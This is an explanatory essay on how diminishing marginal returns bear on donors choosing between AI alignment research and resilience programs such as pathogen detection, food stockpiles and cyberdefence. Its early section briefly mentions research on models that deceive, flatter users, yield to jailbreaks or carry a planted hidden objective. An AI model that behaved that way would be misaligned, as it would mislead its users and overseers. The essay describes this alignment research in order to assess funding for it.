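# Diminishing returns in funding alignment research and resilience programs

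## Marginal returns and why the size of a field matters

An activity has diminishing returns when each extra unit of money or labour achieves less than the one before. Donors who want to reduce the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) face this problem in two quite different kinds of work. Alignment research is technical work to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Resilience programs help society prepare to withstand or recover from a catastrophe, through measures such as emergency food production, backup infrastructure, biodefence and cyberdefence.

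Alignment research and resilience programs both already have money, staff and some results. Where a donor's next dollar will do more good depends on how much each field matters, how much it has already spent, and how quickly its good opportunities run out.

### What the two fields do

Much alignment research consists of training bad behaviour out of a model. Public tests measure several kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and vulnerability to jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards). In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), researchers in the Anthropic Fellows Program had AI agents devise training methods against ten such failures. The best methods significantly reduced the failures they targeted, left general ability largely intact, and also worked on models up to 4.7 times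 larger. They also beat the methods of 28 experienced human researchers, but the humans had at most eight hours each, so the comparison is a weak guide to what a funded team could do in a year.

Other alignment researchers look for hidden aims in a model that seems well behaved. In 2025, Marks and colleagues planted a hidden objective in a model and asked separate teams to find it, as *Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives* (2026) recounts. *Spilling the Beans* (2025) describes another auditing technique, which is to train a model to report its own objectives.

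Resilience work is very different. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, collects wastewater and nasal swabs and sequences all the genetic material in them, so that it can detect pathogens that aren't on any watchlist. According to SecureBio's *Building a three day early warning*, the whole process takes fourteen days, and a $17.2 million grant from the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit tied to the AI company OpenAI, is meant to cut that to three.

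Richards (2025), in *Society's Resilience to a Total Loss of Agriculture*, asked whether the United States could feed itself if every crop died at once. Under rationing, the crops in storage in September, the worst month, would last 21 to 22 months, and in that time the country could probably build enough factories to grow edible bacteria on natural gas. The factories would cost about $530 billion, but nobody has to build them in advance. For now, Richards recommends designing and piloting them, improving the nutritional quality of the food and holding larger crop stocks.

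The field also includes stockpiles of protective equipment for critical infrastructure workers, which Coefficient Giving's *Request for proposals biosecurity* lists among past grants. It also includes the $1 billion of cyberdefence support for essential American services that OpenAI promised in September 2026, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* (2026).

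Funders differ in how they separate alignment research from resilience. Zaremba's *Resilience in the age of AI* describes a program at the OpenAI Foundation that covers biological threats, cyberattacks, the effects of AI on young people and "AI model safety", which includes alignment science. Counting that program's whole budget as resilience funding would therefore misclassify some alignment research. Here, alignment science counts as alignment research whatever the funder calls it.

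### The next dollar and the average dollar

A program's average return is the total good it has done divided by its total cost. The marginal return is the good done by the next dollar, given what the field has already spent. Suppose two invented fields both save lives. The first $10 million in field A saved 100 lives, the second $10 million saved 40, and the third saved 10. Field B is young and has spent only $2 million.

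| | Field A | Field B |
|---|---|---|
| Spent so far | $30 million | $2 million |
| Lives saved so far | 150 | 4 |
| Average return, lives per $1 million | 5 | 2 |
| Marginal return, lives from the next $1 million | 0.4 | 1.5 |

Field A has so far saved two and a half times as many lives per dollar as the other field. But saving another life now costs nearly four times as much in field A as in the other field, because the least expensive opportunities in field A have already been funded.

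People take the best opportunities first, so later funding tends to achieve less. *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, a guide from the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, gives the example of mass immunisation of children. Immunisation is extremely effective, so governments and large foundations already pursue it vigorously, and it is less likely to be a top opportunity for a new funder.

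Owen Cotton-Barratt, writing for Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, points out that the average value of research would be the right measure of an extra dollar's value only if work left undone today could never be done later. Since somebody usually does the work later, an extra dollar mostly produces results sooner, and its value is the benefit of having them sooner.

Marginal returns can also be higher than average returns. SecureBio reports that its laboratory can process more than 80 samples a week but runs well below that because flow cells (the disposable parts on which sequencing machines read DNA) and other consumables are expensive. Earlier donors paid for the laboratory, so until it is full, the next dollar has to pay only for consumables and may buy more sequencing than the average dollar did. SecureBio receives the money, which is a reason for some caution, but the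 cost structure is ordinary. 80,000 Hours allows for such cases and expects increasing returns to be more common within single organisations than across whole problem areas. A donor comparing whole fields can therefore treat diminishing returns as the normal case.

### Scale, tractability and neglectedness

Nobody can observe the marginal return of a whole field directly, so analysts break it into parts that they can estimate. According to *ITN framework*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum (a discussion site for people trying to do as much good as possible with limited resources), Holden Karnofsky developed the informal version around 2013 at GiveWell Labs, a forerunner of the grantmaker Coefficient Giving. Cotton-Barratt gave it a quantitative form in late 2014, which 80,000 Hours then published. The letters stand for importance, tractability and neglectedness; 80,000 Hours calls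 importance "scale" and tractability "solvability". Each part is a ratio:

- Scale is the good done per percent of the problem solved.
- Tractability is the percent of the problem solved per percent increase in resources.
- Neglectedness is the percent increase in resources per extra dollar.

Multiply them and the middle terms cancel:

(good done ÷ % solved) × (% solved ÷ % more resources) × (% more resources ÷ extra $) = good done ÷ extra $

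Suppose that solving a problem completely would save 100,000 lives, so that solving each percent saves 1,000, and that 1% more resources would solve another 0.1% of it. If the field has spent $50 million, an extra $1 million is a 2% increase and saves 1,000 × 0.1 × 2 = 200 lives. If the field has spent $500 million, the same $1 million is a 0.2% increase and saves 20. The problem's size and tractability are the same in both cases, and only the amount already spent differs. Neglectedness is one divided by spending, so for a problem of a given size and tractability, the value of an extra dollar is inversely proportional to the size of the field.

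Cotton-Barratt reached the same form by modelling a research problem of unknown difficulty. He assumed that an extra dollar raises the chance of solving it this year by k/z, where z is the total spent so far and k is a constant. If B is the benefit of having the solution a year sooner, the dollar is worth kB/z. Although he had not set out to reproduce the three factors, B is scale, k is tractability and 1/z is neglectedness.

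His worked example, nuclear fusion, assumes annual spending of $5 billion, an annual benefit of $1,000 billion if research succeeds, and a 50% chance of success by the time total spending reaches 100 times today's total. A dollar of research then returns about $22. If annual spending were $50 billion and the other figures stayed the same, the formula would give about $2.20.

Spending matters so much partly because tractability seems to vary less than the other two factors. In Cotton-Barratt's model, tractability depends on the logarithm of how much more work the problem might need. The logarithm of a hundred is about 4.6 and that of a million about 13.8, so given equal odds of eventual success, a problem that needs a million times today's effort is only about three times less tractable than one that needs a hundred times. *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain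 assumptions)* reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. If doubling the resources solves 10% of a typical problem, a problem ten times less tractable needs ten doublings, or about a thousand times the resources, to make the same progress, and few solvable problems are that hard. Both arguments assume roughly logarithmic returns, and both fail for problems that are impossible or that nobody knows how to attack.

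Researchers can sometimes estimate a field's tractability from its record. Cotton-Barratt illustrates this with medicine: if research budgets grow by 3% a year while healthy life expectancy rises by six months a decade, each 3% increase in total resources has added about 0.6 months of healthy life. Alignment research has no agreed measure like life expectancy, and most resilience programs have not been tested by a catastrophe, so tractability estimates for these two fields rest largely on judgement.

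A commenter under *Most problems* pointed out that tractability also contains spending, in the numerator, because it is defined per percent of existing resources. Multiplying the three factors cancels spending and leaves the slope of the field's benefit curve at its current size. If every dollar bought as much as the last, a field ten times larger would also be ten times more tractable, and its size would make no difference to the donor. The rule that a tenfold larger field offers a tenth of the return holds only if tractability stays constant as the field grows, which is the same as assuming logarithmic returns. *Against neglectedness* argues that the 80,000 Hours definitions give neglectedness too much weight, and this is true wherever returns fall more slowly than the logarithmic curve implies.

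Inconsistent boundaries can also distort these estimates. *ITN 201 pitfalls in ITN BOTECs*, a critique of back-of-the-envelope calculations of this kind, warns against measuring the scale of a broad problem but the spending on only a narrow part of it. A modeller who credits alignment research with the whole value of avoiding an AI catastrophe, but counts only grants with "alignment" in the title, makes the field look more neglected than it is. The same error is easy to make with cyberdefence, since large companies spend heavily to protect their own systems. 80,000 Hours usually counts only direct effort and lowers the solvability score to account for work that others do for their own reasons. Counting all the effort is equally legitimate, but using one method for alignment and the other for resilience distorts the comparison.

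### What a model has to assume

Models that compare the two fields usually compress the numerator, kB in Cotton-Barratt's notation, into one benefit weight for each field, which sets how much the field's progress matters before diminishing returns. The weight for resilience already includes the chance that resilience would help against a powerful AI system. Richards assumes a disaster that kills crops but leaves industry undamaged, and a hostile AI system might damage industry too. Someone who thinks that food factories and pathogen detectors would make a difference in only one AI catastrophe out of ten should cut the part of the weight that comes from AI catastrophes to a tenth, and should not count the same doubt again by choosing a steeper curve.

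Alignment research needs a discount too. *ITN 201* doubts that any amount of technical alignment research could reduce the risk of rogue AI agents making the Earth uninhabitable to about zero, and recommends assigning a problem less importance when the chosen approach can address only part of it. People disagree enormously about both weights. The following sections take them as given and examine how the benefits change at the margin.

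After setting the weights, a modeller still has to choose a baseline, any limit on absorptive capacity, and a returns curve. The baseline is the amount the model counts as already spent in each field, either everything spent to date, as in the formula kB/z, or the current year's budget, as in the fusion example. The limit is the most a field can spend in a period without a sharp fall in quality. The curve determines how fast the marginal return falls as spending grows. Most modellers use logarithmic returns, where each doubling of resources adds the same benefit.

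Leaving out the capacity to use funding can make an empty field look better than it is. Another commenter under *Most problems* had studied adaptation to extreme heat as a possible cause for donors and could not find any organisation working on it. The formula gives a very high return for a field with almost no spending, but in this case there was nowhere to send the money.

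## Theoretical reasons for each shape of curve

The rule that a dollar's value is inversely proportional to past spending comes from a model of research and depends on that model's assumptions about the difficulty of problems. Alignment research and respirator stockpiles have different curves because nobody knows, even to within a factor of ten, what it would cost to align a very capable AI system, while the cost of a warehouse full of respirators is easy to estimate.

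### One problem of unknown difficulty

Cotton-Barratt begins with a single problem that takes a fixed amount of resources, D, to solve. Total spending below D achieves nothing and total spending of D solves the problem completely, so a graph of results against spending would be a single step. But nobody knows in advance where the step is. His examples include how to build an economical fusion reactor and how to write down a concrete description of human values. His rough test for this degree of ignorance is that, for any X, a person should put no more than a 30% probability on D lying between X and 10X.

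Anyone who meets that test has to spread their belief over several orders of magnitude (factors of ten). Cotton-Barratt simplifies by making the spread even on a logarithmic scale, so that D is as likely to lie between $10 million and $100 million as between $100 million and $1 billion. If x is the lowest plausible difficulty and y the highest, the chance of success by the time total spending reaches z is

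ln(z/x) ÷ ln(y/x)

and the slope of that formula is the extra chance from one more dollar:

1 ÷ (z × ln(y/x))

Only z changes as spending grows, so the marginal return is proportional to one divided by spending, which gives the logarithmic curve. Suppose x is $10 million and y is $100 billion. That range covers four factors of ten, so each tenfold increase in spending adds 25 percentage points to the chance of success and each doubling adds 7.5, whether from $20 million to $40 million or from $20 billion to $40 billion. Cotton-Barratt admits that the even spread is never exactly right, but in his illustration it is rarely wrong by much more than a factor of two over the central range.

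Past failure also changes the estimate. If a field has spent $1 billion without solving the problem, and would have recognised a solution, then D must be above $1 billion. This narrows the range of possible values, and the chance that the next dollar solves the problem becomes 1 ÷ (z × ln(y/z)). With the same x and y, the next $1 million then has about a 0.02% chance of solving the problem, twice what the original formula gives. The chance per dollar also falls more slowly than the logarithmic rule implies, by a factor of 6.7 rather than 10 as failed spending rises from $100 million to $1 billion.

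That fall is gentler because the calculation assumes that $100 billion would certainly be enough. In the discussion under the LessWrong copy of *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty*, Cotton-Barratt suggested that if a problem might be impossible, the value of the work should be multiplied by the probability that it can be done. Failure should lower that probability too. If the probability starts at 50%, the fall between $100 million and $1 billion is 8.6-fold, which is closer to the rule.

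An approach can fail because it is bad or because the whole problem is hard. *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty* (2026) analyses a solver who does not know which. When the difficulty is known, the best policy never returns to an abandoned approach, but when it is unknown, returning can make sense. When alignment researchers drop a line of work after a few years without success, the failure is therefore evidence about both that approach and the difficulty of alignment, and they can't easily separate the two.

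The formula also doesn't specify which total z stands for. *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) applies the same logarithmic curve to AI safety in two models, changing only the total used for z. Both compare work that helps if human-level AI arrives within 20 years with work that helps if it arrives 20 to 70 years out. In the first model, z is everything the field will have spent by the time it needs a solution. Early arrival leaves less time to spend, so z is smaller and the next dollar does more. Using median guesses from his colleagues, Cotton-Barratt found that work for early arrival was about three times as valuable, even though they thought early arrival much less likely. The second model assumes that work today attracts proportionally more work later, and z is only what the field has spent so far. In that model, work for late arrival was about 1.5 times as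 valuable.

### A field of many problems

Up to this point the curve describes a chance of success. Cotton-Barratt also derives it for results that a field actually achieves, by treating the field as a collection of many one-off problems, each with its own difficulty and its own benefit. He makes three assumptions:

- The difficulties spread fairly smoothly over several orders of magnitude.
- A problem's benefit has no significant correlation with its difficulty.
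- The benefits are not too heavy-tailed, meaning that no single discovery is far more valuable than the next best.

Suppose a field has ten problems that cost about $1 million each to solve, ten that cost about $10 million and ten that cost about $100 million. The three groups cost about $10 million, $100 million and $1 billion respectively. Since benefit is unrelated to difficulty, solving each group does about the same amount of good, so each tenfold increase in spending adds about the same benefit.

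The logarithmic shape depends mostly on the second assumption. If problems that were ten times harder also brought ten times the benefit, returns would not diminish. If the easiest problems were also the most valuable, which Cotton-Barratt says is sometimes true, returns would diminish faster than logarithmically. The third assumption keeps the curve smooth. Where one discovery is worth more than everything else in the field, he recommends returning to the single-problem model or combining the two models.

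The curve might also depend on the order in which people tackle the problems, and he considers three:

- Under optimal selection, they start with the highest ratio of benefit to cost, which requires knowing both in advance.
- Under difficulty-based selection, they start with the easiest problem whatever its benefit, which requires knowing only the costs.
- Under naive selection, they work on everything at once with equal resources, which requires knowing nothing.

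Real funders have partial information, so their results should fall between those of naive and optimal selection. The argument about groups of problems applies directly to selection by difficulty. It extends to optimal selection because the ratio of benefit to cost also spans several orders of magnitude, though the curve may be logarithmic over a different range.

Naive selection departs further from the rule. Cotton-Barratt's example has 100 problems of equal benefit. The first has a difficulty of 1 and each of the others is 1.05 times as difficult as the one before, so the hardest has a difficulty of about 125. Because the benefits are equal, the marginal return is one divided by the cost of the next solution. The table gives that cost for his example.

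| Units spent so far | Cost of the next solution, easiest first | Cost of the next solution, all in parallel |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 11 | 9 |
| 1,000 | 51 | 34 |
| 2,000 | 101 | 47 |

The logarithmic rule predicts that the marginal return will halve between 1,000 and 2,000 units. Solving the problems in order from easiest to hardest comes very close to that. With parallel work, the return falls only by a factor of about 1.4, because fewer and fewer problems share the money. At 1,000 units, 42 problems are still unsolved and each needs about 0.8 more units before the next one is solved, or about 34 units in total. At 2,000 units, each needs about 2.5 more, but only 19 remain, so the total is about 47. When Cotton-Barratt doubled the number of problems to 200 and kept the same 5% steps, the factor was 1.9, close to the 2 that the rule predicts.

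A gentle curve of this kind is not evidence of good management. After 1,000 units, the parallel approach has solved 58 problems and the easiest-first approach has solved 80. Returns to the parallel approach decline more slowly partly because many fairly easy problems remain unsolved.

Cotton-Barratt doubts that the parallel effect matters much in practice. It arises because the list of open questions gets shorter, but in most fields more work seems to produce more questions. He suggests the classification of finite simple groups, a huge but finite project in mathematics, as a possible exception. Alignment research looks like most fields, since each generation of AI models brings new behaviour to study. Replacing every vulnerable transformer in an electricity grid is closer to the exception, because the list of transformers is finite.

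The same 100 problems show why the rule breaks down at the start of a field. When people take the easiest problem first, the next solution costs 1 unit plus a twentieth of everything spent so far. That cost hardly rises while total spending is well below 20 units. Going from 1 unit of spending to 2 lowers the marginal return by less than 5%, whereas the logarithmic rule would halve it. Difficulties have a lower limit, so returns barely fall until a field has got past its easiest problems. Taken literally, the rule would even give the first dollar an infinite return.

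Returns also have an upper limit, because solving all 100 problems takes about 2,600 units (Cotton-Barratt gives 2,484, which leaves out the hardest one) and further spending achieves nothing. Cotton-Barratt expects returns to be higher than the rule implies early in a field and lower late in it. He cites some historical counts of scientific output that fit, and the philosopher Nicholas Rescher's earlier claim that science as a whole shows logarithmic returns.

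This means that if two programs in a very young field have spent $500,000 and $5 million, and both are still working through their easiest problems, the smaller one's advantage is less than tenfold and may be close to zero.

### Why most problems fall within a hundredfold range of tractability

Few solvable problems are ten times less tractable than a typical one, and *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* adds an upper limit. If doubling resources solves 10% of a typical problem, one doubling would completely solve a problem ten times more tractable, and people seldom leave an important problem that tractable unsolved. If returns are logarithmic, most problems that anybody seriously considers therefore lie within a factor of ten of typical in either direction, a hundredfold range.

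The result limits a common argument about priorities. If one donor thinks that an AI catastrophe matters 300 times more than some other danger, and a second donor answers that the AI problem is probably 300 times less tractable, the second donor must also claim that one of the two problems is very unusual or that returns are not logarithmic.

In Cotton-Barratt's model, tractability equals θ × p ÷ ln(y/z), where p is the probability that the problem can be solved by the time spending reaches y, and θ adjusts for whether success is plausible at anything near today's level of effort. Unusual cases arise because p and θ can be arbitrarily small, whereas the logarithm keeps the last term within about a factor of ten. For a perpetual motion machine, p is nearly zero. Sending people to other stars may be possible, but θ is nearly zero because nobody could do it soon.

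Commenters on *Most problems* disagreed about whether alignment is such a case. One estimated that researchers had spent about 100,000 hours on it (20 people working 20 hours a week for five years) without agreeing on a solution. Another recalled that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an early alignment organisation, saw no promising way to approach the core of the problem. A defender of the argument answered that a student who has spent 100 hours on a hard question should usually still estimate more than a 1% chance of solving it in the next 100, because there might be a trick. The critic replied that a student who had run out of tools could reasonably estimate less than 1%, but admitted to changing their mind repeatedly.

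The hundredfold range also depends on how people define a problem. Another commenter imagined a researcher who will solve alignment after 20 years of work. Today, working on "the part that will be solved tomorrow" is the same activity as working on "alignment", with the same funding. But solving all of alignment is worth vastly more than solving that part, so the part must be vastly more tractable. So the range makes sense only for problems of roughly similar size.

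It doesn't apply to jobs that consist of repeating a known task. The post's example is clearing a heap of rubbish from a back garden, where the cost is roughly proportional to the amount hauled away. Many resilience programs are like this. Doubling a stockpile that covers 1% of the people who need it solves another 1% of the problem, while doubling one that covers 50% solves the remaining half. Tractability therefore rises fiftyfold as the program grows from 1% to 50% coverage.

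### Opportunities that follow a power law

A funder can also ignore difficulty, rank every opportunity by its cost-effectiveness (the good it does per dollar), and fund the list from the top down. The shape of the curve then depends on how many opportunities there are at each level of cost-effectiveness.

Suppose they follow a power law, also called a Pareto distribution. Let m be the cost-effectiveness of the worst opportunity on the list and M the amount of money the whole list could take. The share of that money at cost-effectiveness t has density α × m^α ÷ t^(α+1), where α is the tail index. Adding up everything from the top of the list down to a level q gives the spending needed to get there:

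E = M × (m/q)^α

Solving for q gives the cost-effectiveness of the next opportunity once the funder has spent E:

q = m × (M/E)^(1/α)

The marginal return is the cost-effectiveness of the next opportunity, so it is proportional to spending raised to the power −1/α. This is the isoelastic curve with η = 1/α.

If a funder halves the funding bar, the amount of money it can place grows by a factor of 2^α, where α is the tail index.

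| Tail index α | η | Halving the bar multiplies fundable money by | Spending ten times as much divides the marginal return by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.4 | 100 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 10 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 4 | 3.2 |
| 2.7 | 0.375 | 6.3 | 2.4 |

When α is high, there are many middling opportunities for each excellent one, so a funder who has used up the excellent ones can spend much more before quality drops far. The last row shows the value that the grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving once used for grants recommended by the charity evaluator GiveWell.

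Cotton-Barratt, commenting on this derivation, still felt drawn to the even logarithmic spread for the fundamental difficulty of finding important research breakthroughs. A power law seemed more natural to him where there are very many ways to spend money that do a little good. He thought research funding might be like that, since a funder who advertises a willingness to pay can always find plenty of mediocre research. He added that if other donors are already funding the best work, the best opportunities that remain will all be about equally good.

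The two models are closer than Cotton-Barratt had thought. His example has 100 problems evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale of difficulty, and the total cost of the problems up to difficulty D is roughly proportional to D. Since the benefits are equal, cost-effectiveness is proportional to 1/D. So the money that can be spent at or above a cost-effectiveness of q is proportional to 1/q, which is a power law with α = 1 and gives η = 1, the logarithmic case. When this was pointed out to him, Cotton-Barratt agreed that his even spread described difficulty and the power law described cost-effectiveness. The disagreement about research is therefore about the size of α.

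All of this assumes that benefits add up. Some research is different because people use only the best method anybody has found, and an inferior method adds nothing. Jones (2022), in *Recipes and Economic Growth*, works out how the best of K attempts improves as K grows. The chance that the next attempt beats the record is about 1/K whatever the distribution of quality, as it is for record temperatures in an unchanging climate. The size of the improvement does depend on the distribution:

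- If quality has an exponential tail, each new record beats the old one by the same amount on average. The best result grows with the logarithm of K, so η = 1.
- If quality has a Pareto tail with exponent β, each new record is better by a constant proportion. The best result grows as K^(1/β), so η = 1 − 1/β, or 0.5 when β is 2.
- If quality has a ceiling and is evenly spread below it, the improvements shrink as the record gets near the ceiling, and η = 2.

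Jones, writing about economic growth, also considers ideas that combine. With N ingredients there are 2^N possible recipes, and the logarithm of 2^N is proportional to N. If researchers could try every new ingredient with all the old ones, then even with an exponential tail each ingredient would improve the best recipe by as much as the last. This reasoning applies fairly well to rival methods of training a model, where a developer picks one, but badly to a list of separate weaknesses that each need their own repair.

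### Returns that level off

Some programs can be completed, after which more money adds nothing. A hypothetical stockpile of protective equipment for 20 million essential workers at $40 each would cost $800 million. Up to that total, every $40 protects one more worker, and further spending protects nobody else. If planners equip the most exposed workers first, the return on each additional dollar falls in steps, but there is no reason for it to halve each time spending doubles. Cotton-Barratt excludes such tasks from his model of problems of unknown difficulty. He writes that giving every child a laptop is hard, but that anyone can estimate what it would take.

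Planners often don't know how many people will need the equipment, and that smooths the curve. The value of the last unit stockpiled depends on the chance that an emergency will be big enough to use it. Suppose the number of people in need could be anything from 1 million to 100 million, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. The ten-millionth unit then has a 50% chance of being used and the twenty-millionth a 35% chance. Doubling the stockpile from 10 million to 20 million therefore cuts the marginal return by less than a third, where the logarithmic rule would halve it. As the stockpile nears 100 million, the return falls to zero, much faster than under the logarithmic rule. The uncertainty is the same as in the research model, but the curve is different because half a stockpile still protects half as many people, while an all-or-nothing research problem yields nothing until it is fully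 solved.

Economists sometimes use a smooth curve with a floor. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, assumes that spending can remove only part of the risk, and that each additional dollar removes a constant fraction of the remaining removable risk. In his baseline, the risk of extinction is 1% with no spending, half of that is removable, and spending a year's entire GDP would eliminate half of the removable part. That would lower the risk to 0.75%, spending a second year's GDP would lower it to 0.625%, and no amount would lower it below 0.5%.

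On Jones's curve, past spending lowers the marginal return far less than it does on the logarithmic curve. The marginal return falls appreciably only when spending becomes a noticeable share of GDP. A few billion dollars is about a hundredth of a percent of a year's GDP in the United States, so the next dollar has almost exactly the same effect in a field that has spent $100 million as in one that has spent $3 billion. Under logarithmic returns, it would have thirty times the effect in the smaller field. Jones chose the form for convenience and tested a wide range of values, letting the share removed by spending a year's GDP vary from zero to 99%. He did not fit the curve to any record of safety spending, and he was asking how much a whole society should spend, a question for which the first few billion dollars hardly matter.

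### Returns that rise at first

80,000 Hours' *Stop assuming ‘declining returns’ in small charities* gives fixed costs and specialisation as reasons why returns may increase as a small charity grows. A new organisation has to pay for things that produce nothing by themselves, such as legal registration. One person running a charity alone must do the marketing, the operations and the actual work, while a larger team can hire someone good at each, so the fifth member of staff may well add more than the fourth.

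The same can be true of a whole field. In *A cause can be too neglected*, saulius (2020) describes looking at causes that almost nobody worked on, such as the welfare of fish sold as bait. He had counted their neglect as an advantage, but came to see it as partly a disadvantage, because there was no knowledge to build on and any new organisation would consist entirely of beginners.

The shape of the curve also depends on how the money arrives. As *Returns functions and funding gaps* explains, an organisation that expects a large sum can take risks it otherwise could not, and its returns may rise. If the same total comes in small, unexpected amounts, the organisation will probably spend each one on the next activity on its list, and returns will diminish.

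Feng, writing on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that most real returns follow an S-shaped curve, with a slow start, then rapid growth, then a plateau, and gives solar power as one example. If he is right, a field may be small because it is stuck in the slow part of the curve, and an extra dollar there may do less than in a field that is already growing. *Is neglectedness a strong predictor of marginal impact* argues that diminishing returns are less common than people assume, and that even if every field has them, the field with less money does not necessarily offer the better marginal return.

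Returns rise most sharply when work has no value until it is finished. *Beware point estimates of problem difficulty* compares three kinds of work. Giving cash to very poor people is worth about as much per dollar at every stage. A half-built railway is worth nothing, but the builders know roughly what the rest will cost. A proof of Fermat's last theorem with one step missing is also worth far less than a complete one, and when Fermat wrote the theorem down, nobody could have guessed that proving it would take more than three centuries.

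The expected value of an extra dollar depends heavily on how well donors know what a problem will cost to solve. Imagine that the rest of the world will spend $1 billion on an all-or-nothing problem before a deadline, and that a group of donors could add $100 million. If they are sure that the problem will cost $1.05 billion, their money raises the chance of success from 0 to 100%. If they think the cost could be anything from $10 million to $100 billion, spread evenly on a log scale, their money adds only 1 percentage point, which is ln(1.1) ÷ ln(10,000). If they can narrow the range to between $100 million and $10 billion, it adds 2 points. *Concave and convex altruism* argues more generally that when nobody knows what a project with rising returns will cost, its expected returns diminish.

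People sometimes know enough about a problem to rule out solving it with a small sum. A commenter under *Most problems* gave the example of a COVID vaccine. When the disease appeared, nobody had spent anything on a vaccine, yet going from $1 million to $2 million would clearly not have solved the problem, because neither sum could pay for distribution to billions of people. Going from $100 billion to $200 billion might have. The commenter called the logarithmic curve an "ignorance prior", to be used only until one learns how the problem is structured. Cotton-Barratt describes the general case as a task with one part of unknown difficulty and another that is predictable and expensive. The chance of success stays at zero until spending covers the predictable part.

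### Which curve suits which program

Theory supports a different shape for each main kind of program.

| Program | Expected shape |
|---|---|
| Alignment research | Roughly logarithmic |
| Design and piloting of emergency food production | Roughly logarithmic after a minimum cost |
| Stockpiles, food factories and backup infrastructure | Constant or stepping down, then zero once they meet the need |
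| Pathogen detection | Rising until a laboratory is running, then roughly logarithmic |
| Cyberdefence | Logarithmic for finding and fixing flaws, possibly rising where attackers can switch targets |

Alignment research fits Cotton-Barratt's argument best, because writing down human values was one of his examples of a problem whose difficulty nobody can estimate. People often disagree about whether partial progress on alignment is worth anything. Some think a method that reduces deception in today's models has value by itself, while others think a nearly aligned superintelligent system is about as bad as an unaligned one. Both views lead to a logarithmic curve, because alignment is a field of many problems if partial progress counts and one problem of unknown difficulty if only a full solution counts.

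Knowing more about the cost would change the curve. If alignment turned out to need one large effort, such as a $20 billion program of experiments on the most capable models, small additions would be worth little until the total approached that sum. The curve would also change if much alignment work turned out to be a repetition of one task. AI agents can already devise training methods against well-understood failures, and if each further failure costs about as much to fix as the last, that part of the field may have nearly constant returns as long as new failures keep appearing.

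The strongest case for η below 1 is Cotton-Barratt's own remark about mediocre research. A grantmaker who can place four times as much money by halving the cost-effectiveness bar faces an η of 0.5, however hard the underlying problem is. Someone who believes that a few insights will decide the outcome would object that these middling projects achieve almost nothing per dollar and shouldn't be counted, which pushes η back towards 1 or above it. The two sides disagree about how good the hundredth-best alignment project is, which nobody can reliably measure.

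Pathogen detection follows a logarithmic curve because an outbreak that spreads freely grows exponentially. A laboratory that sequences twice as many samples can detect the outbreak when about half as many people are infected. If infections double every three days, each doubling of the samples brings the warning about three days earlier, whether the laboratory goes from 10 samples a week to 20 or from 1,000 to 2,000. Returns rise until there is enough money for a working laboratory, but a donor who pays only for extra samples at an existing one is on the logarithmic part of the curve. The value of an earlier warning depends on whether anybody acts on it, and that belongs in the benefit weight.

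Emergency food includes two programs with different curves. Piloting a factory that grows edible bacteria is research, with uncertain results and a minimum cost below which no pilot is possible. Building such factories after a disaster would repeat a known task, so each would feed about as many people as the last until everyone had enough. Richards estimates that reaching that point would cost $530 billion. Larger crop stocks have a similar curve. They feed people while the factories are built, so extra months of food lose most of their value once the stocks comfortably outlast the construction.

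Cyberdefence is the hardest field to match to a curve. Finding and fixing software flaws looks like Cotton-Barratt's field of many problems, since some flaws take an afternoon to find and others take years. But an attacker who finds one hospital well defended can move on to the next. If attackers switch easily, protecting the first half of all hospitals may prevent few attacks and protecting the second half may prevent most of them, so returns rise until coverage is nearly complete. If attackers are tied to particular targets, protecting one hospital doesn't affect attacks on the others, and returns are constant or falling. Attackers also keep learning, so defences funded some years ago may no longer protect anyone, and a baseline that counts that spending in full would make the field look more crowded than it is.

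These arguments don't justify a single logarithmic curve for resilience as a whole. Cotton-Barratt's derivation assumes many one-off problems that are not too similar, but resilience consists largely of a few big programs, several of which repeat the same task thousands of times. A funder could still rank the programs by cost-effectiveness and fund them in order, and with enough programs the total would approach a smooth isoelastic curve. With only five or six, the curve has steps. For example, a good stockpile can take hundreds of millions of dollars at a constant return, but once it is full, the marginal return drops to that of the next program.

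## How the curve and current spending decide which field wins

An isoelastic curve is a rough fit for a field made up of a few big programs, but it makes the comparison simple enough to do by hand. If a field has benefit weight w and baseline spending S, its marginal return is w ÷ S^η, where η sets how fast returns fall. Dividing alignment's marginal return by resilience's gives a single ratio:

(alignment weight ÷ resilience weight) × (resilience spending ÷ alignment spending)^η

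The next dollar does more good in alignment research if the ratio is above 1, and in resilience if it is below 1. The formula assumes that both fields have the same η. The first bracket is how the fields would compare if they had spent equal amounts, and the second adjusts for the difference in their spending.

### One example, three answers

Suppose, using invented figures, that alignment research has ten times the weight of resilience, and that the two fields have spent $1,000 million and $10 million respectively. The ratio is then 10 × 0.01^η.

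- If η = 1, the ratio is 10 × 0.01 = 0.1, so the next dollar does ten times as much good in resilience.
- If η = 0.5, it is 10 × 0.1 = 1, and the two fields are equally good.
- If η = 0.375, it is 10 × 0.178 = 1.8, and alignment is the better choice.

Only the curve differs between the two cases. Under logarithmic returns, the hundredfold gap in spending becomes a hundredfold gap in marginal returns, which outweighs the tenfold difference in weight. At η = 0.375, the same spending gap produces only a 5.6-fold gap in marginal returns, too small to outweigh the difference in weight.

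The break-even exponent is the logarithm of the weight ratio divided by the logarithm of the spending ratio. With a weight ratio of 10 and a spending ratio of 100, it is ln 10 ÷ ln 100 = 0.5. At the same spending ratio, it would be 0.24 for a weight ratio of 3, 0.74 for 30, and 1 for 100. If a donor's estimate of 10 could be ten times too high or too low, the break-even exponent could be anywhere between 0 and 1, so almost any plausible curve could favour either field.

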